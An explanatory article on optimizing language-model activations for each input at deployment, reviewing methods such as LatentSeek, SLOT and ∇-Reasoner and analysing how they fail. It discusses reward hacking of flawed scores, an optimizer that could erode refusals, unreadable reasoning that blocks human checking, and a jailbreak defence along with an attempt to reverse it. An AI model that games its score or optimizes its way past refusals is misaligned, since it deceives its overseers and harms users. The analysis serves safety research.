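# Optimizing a Model's Activations for Each Input at Deployment: How It Works and How It Fails

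## What optimizing a model's internals for each input means

Per-input optimization is a technique in which software adjusts some of a trained neural network's internal numbers separately for each question before returning an answer. Ordinarily, a language model runs without this adjustment. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, and every question then goes through the same weights. Per-input optimization adds a search in which the software scores a draft answer, changes some internal quantity in a direction that should raise the score, and runs the model again.

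Suppose a user asks a model what twelve pens cost if three cost $2. The model drafts a solution that starts by multiplying twelve by two and ends at $24. The software then prompts the same model to grade the draft on a scale from −1 (bad) to 0 (good), and the grade is −0.8. Each word of the draft was determined by its own vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The software shifts the vectors for the first fifth of the draft to make the words they produced less likely, turns the shifted vectors back into words, and has the model continue from there. The new draft starts by sorting the pens into four groups of three and ends at $8. Its grade is −0.1, which is above a preset threshold, so the software stops revising, shows the user $8, and discards the shifted vectors.

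The pens and the grades are an illustration, but the procedure is that of LatentSeek, the method introduced in *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). LatentSeek allows about ten rounds and typically needs fewer than three. In the example, the loop chose the second draft because the model graded it higher, and no part of the loop had access to the correct price.

Other methods of this kind share the skeleton. Call the adjustable quantity v and the score S(v). One round is then

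v ← v + η ∇S(v)

where ∇S, the gradient, has one entry for each number in v, giving how fast S would rise if that number alone went up, and η is a small step size. If v is (1.0, 0.0), the gradient is (0.5, −2.0) and η is 0.1, the new v is (1.05, −0.2). Around this line a method needs a starting value (usually whatever the network computed unaided), a stopping rule (a number of rounds, or a score that is good enough) and a reset that discards v before the next input. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, use the word "episodic" for model updates with such a reset, and they point out its price, since reloading the original parameters for each input slows the system down. Without the reset, changes pile up, and one person's input can affect the answer that the next person gets.

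When the score depends on words that the model has sampled, the gradient has to be estimated, because it cannot pass through the choice of a word. LatentSeek uses a standard reinforcement learning method, which estimates the gradient as R × ∇ log p(x | v), where x is the sampled text, R is its reward and p(x | v) is the probability of that text given v. A positive reward makes the text more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. LatentSeek's rewards never exceed zero, so with one draft per round, the step can only make that draft less likely, more strongly when the reward is lower, without indicating which answer would be better.

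The variable v can be a quantity from any stage of the process that turns text into a next token. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector at every token position, called the activation or hidden state. A mechanism called attention lets each position use the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities, uses them to pick the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process.

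### Three early versions

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, brought the idea to large pretrained language models in a paper presented in 2020. They were after control, not accuracy. They wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to write on a chosen topic or in a chosen mood without any retraining. The score came from a separate "attribute model", either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier, which estimates p(a | x), the probability that a text x has the attribute a. Bayes' rule gives

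log p(x | a) = log p(a | x) + log p(x) + constant

so the text to look for is one that has the attribute and that GPT-2 would also have found probable, and the method climbs both terms.

The method changes the attention cache, the vectors (keys and values) that each layer stores for past tokens and that later tokens draw on. Before sampling each new token, the software works out which shift in the cache would make the attribute more probable and takes 3 to 10 gradient steps. Given the prompt "The potato", the model wrote a warning that potatoes can ruin the immune system and even kill under a negative-sentiment score, and a cheerful family recipe for potato chips under a positive one. To keep the text fluent, the method adds a KL penalty, which grows as the modified next-token probabilities depart from the original ones, and samples from a blend of the modified and original probabilities.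 *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) uses the same two-part sum. It starts from the model's own hidden state h and adjusts it to increase log p(c | h) + log p(h), where c is the condition that the text should contain step-by-step reasoning.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, optimized an image classifier's weights rather than its activations. During training, the network learns both to name the object in an image and to tell by what angle the image has been rotated. The two tasks share the lower layers. At deployment, in a method called test-time training, the software rotates each unlabeled image and trains the shared layers for ten gradient steps on the rotation task. The correct answer is available because the software applied the rotation.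 The software then classifies the image with the updated weights and discards the update. In a second version, it takes one step per image and keeps the update, which helped more when many images with the same kind of damage came in a row.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) dropped the rotation task and used the model's confidence as the score. It measures confidence by entropy, H = −Σ p log p over the possible classes, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Tent lowers the entropy by adjusting scales and shifts that make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. For a single picture, the optimum is trivial because the model can give all the probability to whichever class already leads, even if that class is wrong. Tent therefore optimizes shared parameters over a batch of pictures and carries the changes over from batch to batch. This makes it test-time adaptation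 to a stream of inputs rather than per-input optimization in the strict sense.

Weight updates became compute-intensive and unstable with large language models, and Ji and colleagues report that changing the prompt became the mainstream way to adapt them. Starting in 2025, a series of papers applied the gradient loop to reasoning problems, mostly school and competition mathematics. By April 2026, *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, listed inference-time latent optimization as its own category, covering methods that optimize the hidden states and usually keep the weights fixed. *LatentWeave* (2026) has since applied it to multimodal models, which handle other kinds of input besides text.

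### Where the variable sits

The most useful distinctions among the newer methods are where v sits and where S comes from. The location of v determines how a change to v reaches the rest of the computation.

In LatentSeek, v is a set of last-layer hidden states, each of which is used only to determine a token. The model then continues from that token as if a user had typed it, so two different vectors that decode to the same token have the same effect on everything that follows. Even if a vector is unusual, the layers that compute the rest of the answer receive only ordinary tokens, though the sequence of tokens may be gibberish.

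*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead inserts extra vectors at a chosen layer in the middle of the network, between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the answer. The layers above attend to these vectors directly at every later token. The vectors need not correspond to any words, and there may be no text that would produce them. The same is true of Plug and Play's shifted cache and of optimized input embeddings, which are the earliest place to intervene. *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) appends a few placeholder tokens to the prompt and adjusts their embeddings, which then pass through every layer.

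*SLOT* (2025) adds one vector δ to the last hidden state h at every position. If W is the matrix that produces the logits, then W(h + δ) = Wh + Wδ, so this last-layer change only adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each token's logit throughout the answer. On grade-school word problems, it raised the logits of tokens such as "think" and "reasoning" and lowered the logit of the end-of-text token the most, which tends to make answers longer.

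One step closer to the output, *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the logits of a draft and keeps at most one new token per round, only if a fresh continuation from that token scores higher. Temporary weight changes are at the other extreme, because they can affect every position of every text until the weights are reset. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) updates a small add-on to a language model's weights this way, but over batches of test questions rather than for one question at a time.

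### What supplies the score

The score is a proxy for a true goal, such as a correct answer, that nobody can measure when the model is in use. Some proxies are more closely related to the answer than others.

SLOT's score has nothing to do with it. The method takes a few steps (three in most of its tests) to make the *prompt* more probable, before the model has written a word of reply. Why should that help? Hu and colleagues, who use a similar score, give an argument that applies far beyond their own method. Write G for the true goal. For a small step,

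G(v + η∇S) ≈ G(v) + η ∇G · ∇S

so a step up the proxy also improves the goal whenever the two gradients point broadly the same way, that is, when their product is not negative. Hu and colleagues checked this on 400 batches of question-and-answer pairs, with the probability of the question as S and the probability of the right answer as G, and found a non-negative product in 98.75% of them. Sun and colleagues had arrived at much the same condition, in a simplified mathematical model, for their rotation task. This is decent evidence that a first small step tends to go the right way. It is no evidence about the fiftieth step, because the approximation holds only near the starting point and the two gradients can part company further on.

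Confidence is a little closer to the answer. Ye and colleagues compute it at each placeholder position as the average negative log-probability of the k most probable next tokens. This average rises as one token takes nearly all the probability and leaves the others with almost none. With k = 2, an even split scores 0.69 and a split of 99 to 1 scores 2.31. Ye and colleagues concede that confidence is not a perfect proxy for correctness, and their measure is computed only at the placeholders, not on the finished answer.

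A self-reward, as in LatentSeek, does score the finished answer, but the model that wrote the answer also scores it. A reward model is a separate network trained to predict how good an answer is, and ∇-Reasoner uses one together with the probability of the text. Some learned scoring networks don't use the text at all. In *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a small network takes the last hidden state, 4,096 numbers, and returns a single value, and the software edits the hidden state to raise that value. The optimizer is then changing the scoring network's input directly.

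The proxy and the goal are the same only when the checker is exact. Li and colleagues ran an idealized version of LatentSeek with a checker that had access to the correct solutions. This helps show what the search could achieve, but no such checker is available for a question nobody has answered. Outside research, exact checkers exist for tasks that can be tested mechanically, such as writing a program that must pass a fixed set of tests, though the tests may be incomplete.

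| Method | What moves | Score | How the change reaches later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play, Dathathri and colleagues | Attention cache, all layers | Attribute model, with a KL penalty | Directly, through attention |
| Test-time training, Sun and colleagues | Weights of the lower layers | Rotation task | Not applicable (images) |
| Tent, Wang and colleagues | Scales and shifts, under 1% of weights | Confidence | Not applicable (images) |
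| *SLOT* | One vector at the last layer | Likelihood of the prompt | As a constant shift in the logits |
| LatentSeek, Li and colleagues | Last-layer states | Self-reward, or an exact checker | Only as ordinary tokens |
| Thinking on the Fly, Ye and colleagues | Placeholder embeddings | Confidence | Directly, through every layer |
| ∇-Reasoner, Wang and colleagues | Logits | Reward model plus likelihood of the text | Only as ordinary tokens |
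| GradCuit, Yu and colleagues | Vectors inserted at a middle layer | Reward on the answer | Directly, through the layers above |

### What it is not

Three better-known techniques each share something with this loop. Best-of-N sampling uses only a score. The model writes N answers, a reward model rates them, and the user gets the top-rated one. The unaltered model wrote every candidate, so selection can go wrong only by preferring a bad answer from that set.

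A steering vector changes a model's activations without any search at deployment. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which researchers collect a model's activations on instructions to be honest and on instructions to lie, then subtract one set from the other. The difference is a direction that represents honesty. In the simplest form of steering, the software then adds such a vector to the activations on every new input. Researchers may use optimization to find the vector, but they finish before the user asks a question.

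Fine-tuning changes the weights once, usually on a large set of labelled examples, and the result serves a whole task or product. Developers can test a fine-tuned model or a steering vector before release. With per-input optimization, they can test the procedure on sample questions, but the vector that will shape a particular answer does not exist until the question comes in. The method also combines optimizing for a score, as best-of-N does, with changing the internals, as steering does, which makes it harder to tell which of the two caused a failure.

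### Use in products

Researchers have released code for several of these methods and run them on open models. Whether any widely used product works this way is much less clear. The technical literature treats the opposite as normal. *In-Place Test-Time Training*, a paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, starts from a static "train then deploy" pattern and lists what has kept weight updates out of current language models: architectures that do not fit, the cost in computation, and training objectives poorly matched to language. VentureBeat, covering related research, also described standard deployment as the use of frozen models. In November 2026 *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) still took it as given that developers train a language model once and then freeze it. (That paper's own method is a borderline relative of the ones here, since its edits to the weights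 persist and use no gradients.)

The extra computation is one plausible reason. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the network, which by Ji and colleagues' figure takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces an output, and the loop may need several backward passes. *SLOT* avoids most of this computation by working only at the final layer, so this reason applies less to it. *∇-Reasoner* acknowledges that fitting its method into existing serving systems needs more work.

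The most suggestive commercial news concerns Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. In *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, Gilad (2026) wrote that the company's product, due in August, is meant to let models adapt to the user in real time. The method is unconfirmed, and could be gradient steps or just as easily stored notes that the software adds to the prompt. No major chat product is publicly confirmed to optimize activations or temporary weights for each request, but this can't be ruled out because companies seldom publish how they serve their models.

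### Three candidate diagnoses

When the loop raises its score and the answer gets worse, or becomes harmful, there are three explanations to consider.

- **A flawed score exploited:** the optimizer has found a state where the proxy score is high and the true result is poor, because the score is wrong about states of that kind.
- **An adversarial perturbation:** the optimizer has found a small change that alters the network's output far more than a random change of the same size would.
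- **An off-distribution activation:** the optimizer has produced an activation unlike those the network computes on ordinary inputs, so the later layers are working on something that training never covered.

One failure can fit more than one diagnosis, and the literature has mixed them from the start. Dathathri and colleagues warned that their updates, left unchecked, would quickly give "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text moved into low-probability regions, which combines the second diagnosis with something like the third. The ∇-Reasoner paper warns of reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed score, and attributes it to drift away from the texts on which the reward model is well calibrated. Both warnings concern improbable text, so they only resemble the third diagnosis, which concerns activations that no text would produce.

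A single case can meet more than one of these definitions because each describes a different aspect of it: an error in the score, the effect of a change relative to its size, or where an activation ends up. A case can also meet only one. Best-of-N can exploit a flawed score without changing any activations, and a large random vector can push an activation far outside its usual range without using a score.

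## The case that it is a safe way to get better answers

Researchers who build these methods write mostly about accuracy. None argues at length that per-input optimization is safe, but their papers contain the parts of such an argument. The weights stay frozen, so a bad update cannot damage the model itself. The optimizer takes few steps, and the software discards the changes before the next input. The search also starts from the model's own answer or the user's original prompt, which is usually reasonable.

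Training a model to reason better risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before, as Li and colleagues point out. A method that never changes the weights cannot cause this, and with a reset after every input, one user's question cannot affect another user's answer. However, these protections apply only to later answers. A network with frozen weights will still compute a terrible answer from bad activations, so the quality of the current answer depends on how far the optimizer moves the activations and whether the score distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

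### How LatentSeek revises an answer

LatentSeek has the most thorough set of tests, so it is a good method to check the argument against. It uses the same loop as the pen example. The model grades its own draft, and the software revises the last-layer states behind the draft's opening, typically the first 10% or 20% of the solution. The software then turns each revised state into its most probable token. The loop ends when a grade passes the threshold or after ten rounds.

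The grade combines the results of four prompts, which check whether the final answer is right, whether the solution addresses the problem as stated, whether the calculations are correct, and whether there is a clear final answer. In the standard setting, the calculations and the clear answer count double, so the check on whether the final answer is right makes up a sixth of the grade.

The gradient step has a simple form. For a state z that produced token x, with grade R, it is

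z ← z + η R (w(x) − Σ p(j) w(j))

where w(j) is the row of the output matrix that belongs to token j, p(j) is that token's probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Since R is negative, z moves away from the token it just produced and toward a weighted average of all the tokens, which favours the runners-up. If "To" had a probability of 60% and "First" had 30%, a few such steps could put "First" in the lead. The published examples look like this: a solution that began "To find the total number" came back beginning "First solve the total".

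The gradient passes only through the output matrix, so Yu and colleagues class LatentSeek as "output-side" optimization. Li and colleagues estimate that this partial backward pass takes less than half a percent of the computation of a forward pass, so nearly all the extra computation goes into writing and grading new drafts.

Li and colleagues deliberately update each state independently of the others, because otherwise the search would concentrate on the first token, on which everything later depends. They support this choice with an analogy to interactive proofs, a topic in complexity theory in which several provers who cannot communicate try to convince a verifier. They call the analogy heuristic and conclude from it that independent updates do little harm if the base model is strong and the reward tracks correctness.

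### What it gained

Li and colleagues tested LatentSeek on GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American high-school competition). They used five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two prompts, one requiring the final answer in a box and the other requiring the whole reply in JSON, a structured data format. The table gives average accuracy over the five models, in percent. Best-of-3 uses the same self-reward to choose among three independent drafts.

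| Benchmark and prompt | Step-by-step prompting | Best-of-3 | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, boxed | 73.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 60.8 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024, boxed | 4.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024, JSON | 0.7 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

LatentSeek raised all the averages, but its largest gains came in large part from correcting a model's bad reaction to the prompt format. With the JSON prompt, the 1.5B model rose from 15.3% to 44.2% on GSM8K, but it scored 68.1% without optimization when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 50.2% to 78.5% with the boxed prompt, but the JSON prompt alone gave it 69.1%. A developer could have gotten a good part of these gains by trying the other prompt. The 14B model gained less than a point on GSM8K, where it already scored 92%, and about three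 points on MATH-500.

A newer 4B model, Qwen3, went from 63.3% to 73.3% on AIME 2024 with the boxed prompt, solving three more of the thirty problems.

In *Amortized Latent Steering*, Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025) replaced the optimization loop with one steering vector computed in advance. They report that it beat LatentSeek on GSM8K and MATH-500 in every setting they tried. They had a competing method to promote, as did Li and colleagues, so the size of the benefit from optimizing for each input is uncertain and may depend a lot on prompts and settings.

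The claim that the optimizer takes few steps is better supported. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the loop averaged 0.6 to 1.4 rounds per question, depending on the benchmark and the prompt. An average below one means many first drafts passed the grading and were returned unchanged. For the 14B model on GSM8K with the boxed prompt, the average was 0.05, so at least 95% of the answers were unchanged first drafts.

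### Where the gain comes from

Li and colleagues tested the method's components in several experiments. In the first, they replaced the self-reward with an exact checker, which returns 0 if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K, from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500 and from 8.6% to 13.0% on AIME 2024, averaged over both prompts. The search can therefore find many correct answers that it misses with the self-reward, either because the self-reward scores them too low or because a wrong answer scores high enough to end the search first.

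When the loop received a constant reward of −1 for every draft, accuracy on GSM8K with the JSON prompt fell by 14 points, from 77.2% to 63.0%, close to the 61.6% the models reach with no optimization. Adding random noise to the stored states once, with no gradient, left accuracy about 14 points below LatentSeek, which is also near the accuracy without optimization.

The experiments suggest that the exact checker outperforms the constant reward, at about 90% versus about 63%, only because it stops the loop at a correct answer. A constant −1 never reaches the threshold, so under the published algorithm the loop runs all ten rounds on every question, including those the model had right at the start. The exact checker also returns −1 for every wrong answer, so its updates follow the same rule as the constant reward's until a correct answer turns up. The noise experiment had no judge either, since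 it tried one random change and kept the result. Li and colleagues instead take these results to mean that the gains come from the guidance of the gradient.

On this reading, LatentSeek works much like best-of-N. It keeps moving away from rejected drafts until the judge accepts one. Its updates seem to produce better candidates than independent sampling, since LatentSeek beat best-of-10 by 77.2% to 66.7% on GSM8K with the JSON prompt. (Most of that margin comes from the 1.5B model, which scored only 7.7% with best-of-10. Without that model, the margin is about 4 points.) This mostly supports the safety argument, because a loop that stops at the first acceptable draft puts much less optimization pressure on a flawed score than one that raises the score as far as it can. But the method still depends heavily on the judge.

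To test the judge's accuracy, Li and colleagues counted a self-reward above −0.2 as approval and compared it with the known answers for every draft the loop had explored on GSM8K. The two agreed in 83% of cases on average, from 77% for the 1.5B model to 90% for the 14B model. The figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate approvals of wrong drafts, which end the search on a wrong answer, from rejections of right drafts, which discard a right answer. The 14B model's first drafts were right 92% of the time, so even a judge that approved everything would have looked fairly accurate.

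When a separately trained, publicly available reward model provided the score, average GSM8K accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 77.2% with the self-reward. Two of the five models did worse than they had without optimization, with Qwen2-7B dropping from 65.2% to 61.2% and Qwen2.5-14B from 91.8% to 91.1%. The average over all five models was still about 3 points higher than without optimization, but frozen weights, a step limit and a start from the model's own answer did not prevent these two losses.

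The most striking result came from using the exact checker with up to 256 rounds. The 1.5B model reached 82.8% on MATH-500, ahead of the 74.6% that Li and colleagues list for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. On AIME 2024 it reached 23.3%, using 212 rounds on average. These scores need the most care to interpret because the checker checks only the final answer, so it accepts lucky guesses as well as sound solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 different random guesses would include the right one about a quarter of the time.

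### Correct answers with unreadable reasoning

LatentSeek's revised solutions are often garbled. In one problem, two trains travel 80 miles west and then 150 miles north. The model's original solution was readable but gave the wrong answer, 197.5 miles. The revised solution contained phrases like "let'll more understand it down step two andLet" but ended with the correct answer, 230. With Llama 3.1 8B, many solutions opened with fragments such as "thecy" and "theella".

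Li and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning path for a language model may be fundamentally different from a human one. Their examples also fit a simpler explanation. The update promotes second-choice tokens one position at a time without regard to the neighbouring ones, which is likely to produce incoherent text, and the unmodified model then returns to a coherent solution. In a problem about guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, the revised solution begins with barely grammatical text but later contains a clear sum of three guesses and a division by three. To find out whether the garbled part does any reasoning, one could replace it with other nonsense and see whether accuracy drops, but the paper reports no such test.

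Either way, the answer becomes harder for a person to check. A reader following the steps can spot a solution that multiplies by 1.15 where it should have used 1.5, but can't check garbled text like "step two andLet". The garbling is in the opening, where a solution normally sets out its plan.

The garbling also limits how much the optimizer can safely change, because the grading prompts have to work on the same text. Li and colleagues warn that too many incoherent tokens can make the reward unreliable. In their tests, most models did worse once the optimizer revised more than 20% of the states, and the 1.5B model's performance dropped steeply. *Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026), which applies a related method to questions about images, reports that revising half the span worked best and that revising all of it also did harm. The method does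 not guarantee small changes, so a developer has to tune for them on each model and task.

### ∇-Reasoner: making fluency part of the score

Wang and colleagues deal with broken text by penalizing it. Given a question x and a draft y, ∇-Reasoner lowers the loss

L(y) = −log π(y | x) − λ r(y | x)

where π is the probability the language model gives the draft, r is a reward model's score, and λ sets how much the reward counts. A draft that the reward model likes but that the language model finds very improbable gets a poor loss.

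Text consists of separate tokens, and no gradient can push a "×" slightly toward a "+". The method therefore adjusts the logits behind each token and uses a device called the straight-through estimator. Take three candidate tokens with logits 2.0 for "×", 1.5 for "+" and 0 for "−", which correspond to probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. When the software computes the loss, both networks receive a plain "×". When it computes the gradient, it treats the token as the 57/35/8 mixture, so it can work out whether a little more "+" would help. If it would, the logit for "+" rises step by step until it takes the lead, and from then on the networks receive a "+". In symbols, the token vector is

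y = onehot(argmax z) + softmax(z) − stopgrad(softmax(z))

(leaving out a temperature setting). The last two terms cancel in value, but the gradient sees only the first of them.

One published example works this way. The problem asks for Josh's profit after he buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Without optimization, the model calculates the new value as 80,000 × 1.5 and gets a loss of $10,000. Optimization changes the "×" to a "+", and a later round changes the start of "120,000" to "200,000". The model then gives the correct answer, a profit of $70,000.

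After 20 gradient steps, the software samples only the next token from the new logits. It keeps a changed token only if a fresh continuation from it gets a higher reward than the old draft. It then moves to the following token, with a limit of eight full drafts per question in the main experiments. This acceptance rule protects well against bad gradients but not against a bad reward model, because the same network supplies the gradient and scores the result.

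The gradient clearly leads to text that the reward model scores higher. When Wang and colleagues sampled new drafts without the gradient, the rule rejected about 66% of them, as probability theory predicts for eight draws from an unchanged distribution. With the gradient, the rule rejected 29% to 40%.

The gain in correct answers is more modest. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.2% when it wrote a single answer, 77.8% with best-of-8 and 80.4% with ∇-Reasoner. For the other two models, ∇-Reasoner beat best-of-8 by 0.8 and 3.6 points, in a single run each. On AIME 2025, taking the most common of eight answers beat ∇-Reasoner on both Qwen models. In one benchmark, ∇-Reasoner used about 26 times as many arithmetic operations as best-of-8, but much of the extra computation ran in parallel and the estimated running time was only 12% longer.

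### The theorem behind it

Wang and colleagues also prove a result that supports the safety argument in a more principled way. Developers already train language models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which means looking for a new distribution ρ over answers that maximizes

λ E[r(y)] − KL(ρ ‖ π)

The first term rewards high scores and the second penalizes departure from the original model. The best ρ has a known form: it is proportional to π(y) exp(λ r(y)). Now compare this with the loss above. Since L(y) = −log[π(y) exp(λ r(y))], an answer with a low loss is exactly one to which the trained model would give a high probability. The theorem states that if one draws an answer from the original model and moves it according to

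dy/dt = −∇L(y) + √2 × random noise

then in the long run the answer is a sample from the distribution that training would have produced. Optimizing each answer at deployment would then be equivalent to a familiar kind of training, without changing any weights.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It treats text as a point in a continuous space, where the model and the reward are defined even between tokens. It also assumes noise at every instant, infinitesimal steps, unlimited time, and convergence. The actual algorithm takes 20 steps of ordinary size on logits, adds no noise to them, and keeps at most one new token per round. Without noise, descent moves toward a nearby low point of the loss instead of sampling from the whole distribution. The theorem is therefore a reason to think the design is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee how the actual algorithm behaves.

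Even in the ideal case, the method would have the same faults as the training it imitates. Suppose the original model gives a bad answer a probability of one in a thousand, and the reward model overrates it so that λr is 7 higher for that answer than for every other. This multiplies the bad answer's odds by exp(7), or about 1,100, and raises its probability to just over one half.

In practice, the two approaches gave similar results. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, ∇-Reasoner scored 71.0% on MATH-500, and a copy of the model that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on 35,000 problems scored 70.8%.

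### SLOT: one vector fitted to the prompt

SLOT makes the smallest change of these methods. It fits a single last-layer vector, δ, to the prompt in three steps. The vector starts at zero, stays fixed while the model writes its answer, and is discarded before the next input. The software can store the prompt's hidden states and reuse them, so five steps lengthened the running time by only 8%.

*SLOT* also covers the widest range of models, up to 70 billion parameters. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 57.5% to 66.2%. Part of the gain came from following the required answer format, which the model had often ignored. Across twelve other models, AIME 2024 scores rose for eleven and stayed level for one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, ten models improved and two got slightly worse. On MATH-500, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points, which are hard to distinguish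 from chance.

The AIME gains are less certain than they look, because one problem is worth 3.3 points. *SLOT* reports that one 1.5B model solved 8 of 30 problems unaided, and 10, 9, 8, 9 and 7 after one to five optimization steps at the standard step size. Three steps gave no improvement here, and five did worse than none. The main results, which also use three steps, list a gain of one problem for the same model. With a larger step size, the model solved 12 problems after four or five steps. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they suggest that a small, fixed number of steps does not guarantee improvement.

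### Using the optimizer to make answers safer

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) takes the most direct route by using safety itself as the score. It builds on the same authors' *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), which used the same approach to reduce toxic language in models that only continue a text. The newer paper applies the approach to chat models that already have safety training, and to prompts written to get around that training.

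The method adjusts the matrix X of input embeddings for the user's prompt. Its score comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, an online classifier that rates a text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. The score to be lowered, Φ(X), is the highest of these ratings for the model's reply. Software cannot compute a gradient through an online service, so it estimates one by trial. It adds random noise U to the embeddings eight times, has the model reply each time, and computes

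g = average of [(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ] × U

where μ is the scale of the noise. If some noise pattern makes the reply more harmful, it gets a large positive weight, and the software then steps in the opposite direction. The loop ends when the rating falls below 0.1 or after ten rounds. If the first reply is already below 0.1, nothing changes.

Saglam and Kalogerias also limit how far the embeddings can move, to keep them out of regions the model was not trained on. Every step has a fixed length, and the altered embeddings must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with the originals. This limit is loose, allowing an angle of about 78 degrees. Even so, the nearest vocabulary token to each altered embedding was always the original token, so converting the altered prompt back into text would give the user's own words.

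Five models were tested on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 400 plain ones from HarmBench. The table shows how many replies the classifier flagged.

| Model | WildJailbreak, before | After | HarmBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

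Four of the models needed only one or two rounds on average when the loop ran at all. On Llama, the best of three rival defences left 85 WildJailbreak replies flagged, and two of the three increased the number of flagged replies on HarmBench. Gemma is the exception, and Saglam and Kalogerias sensibly conclude from this that the method amplifies a model's existing safety training but cannot fully replace it.

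The zeros are less impressive than they seem because the same classifier serves as both target and measure. The loop runs until the classifier's rating is below 0.1, and then the researchers use the same classifier to judge whether the reply is harmful. A count of zero therefore shows that the optimizer reached its target. The paper does not test whether a person, or even a different classifier, would rate the replies harmless. The classifier was also given only the first 128 tokens of each reply. Saglam and Kalogerias consider this enough because any harmful passage within that window raises the rating, but a harmful reply that opens with a long harmless preamble could pass.

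According to the paper, a refusal that repeats the harmful request can also get a high rating, so some of the eliminated flags may have been refusals that the optimizer merely reworded.

Saglam and Kalogerias also report that they tried running the method backwards to make replies more harmful, and failed. They suggest that the ratings of an aligned model's replies are so low, and vary so little under small changes, that the estimated gradient is mostly noise. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, and someone who can run the model's weights could compute exact gradients instead of estimating them from eight noisy trials.

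### What nobody measured

The LatentSeek, ∇-Reasoner and SLOT papers measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics, on open models that were small or mid-sized by the standards of the time. Only SLOT tested anything larger than 14 billion parameters. None of the three tested whether an optimized model still refuses harmful requests. The SLOT paper lists risks to alignment among the known problems of adapting language models at deployment, but does not test for them.

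Saglam and Kalogerias ran their method on 210 harmless prompts that look like attacks, and the harm ratings did not go up. This rules out one kind of side effect, but harm ratings don't measure whether the replies stayed as helpful or as accurate as before, or whether the model began to refuse prompts it should answer.

The missing test matters for LatentSeek because one of its grading prompts checks that a solution reaches a definite final answer, and gives "I cannot solve this problem" as an example of a reply that fails. This is reasonable in mathematics. But if a developer kept a similar check for general questions, a polite refusal would get a low grade, and repeated updates would move the model away from the first tokens of the refusal until it wrote something that counts as an answer.

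## The case that the optimizer exploits a flawed score

If a grading prompt gives refusals lower scores, an optimization loop that removes them is working as designed. The score is wrong for this one kind of reply, and it is the only signal the optimizer uses.

An optimizer exploiting a flawed score is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in designing AI agents, recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

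### How a good score can pick a bad answer

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. It gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) another 49%, and a bad one (0.4) the remaining 2%. A reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, so the score would look excellent in a test on the model's ordinary answers.

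The optimizer multiplies each answer's probability by exp(b × score) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number b sets how hard the optimizer optimizes. The theorem behind ∇-Reasoner uses the same formula, with λ in place of b, so the example also describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

| b | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
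| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

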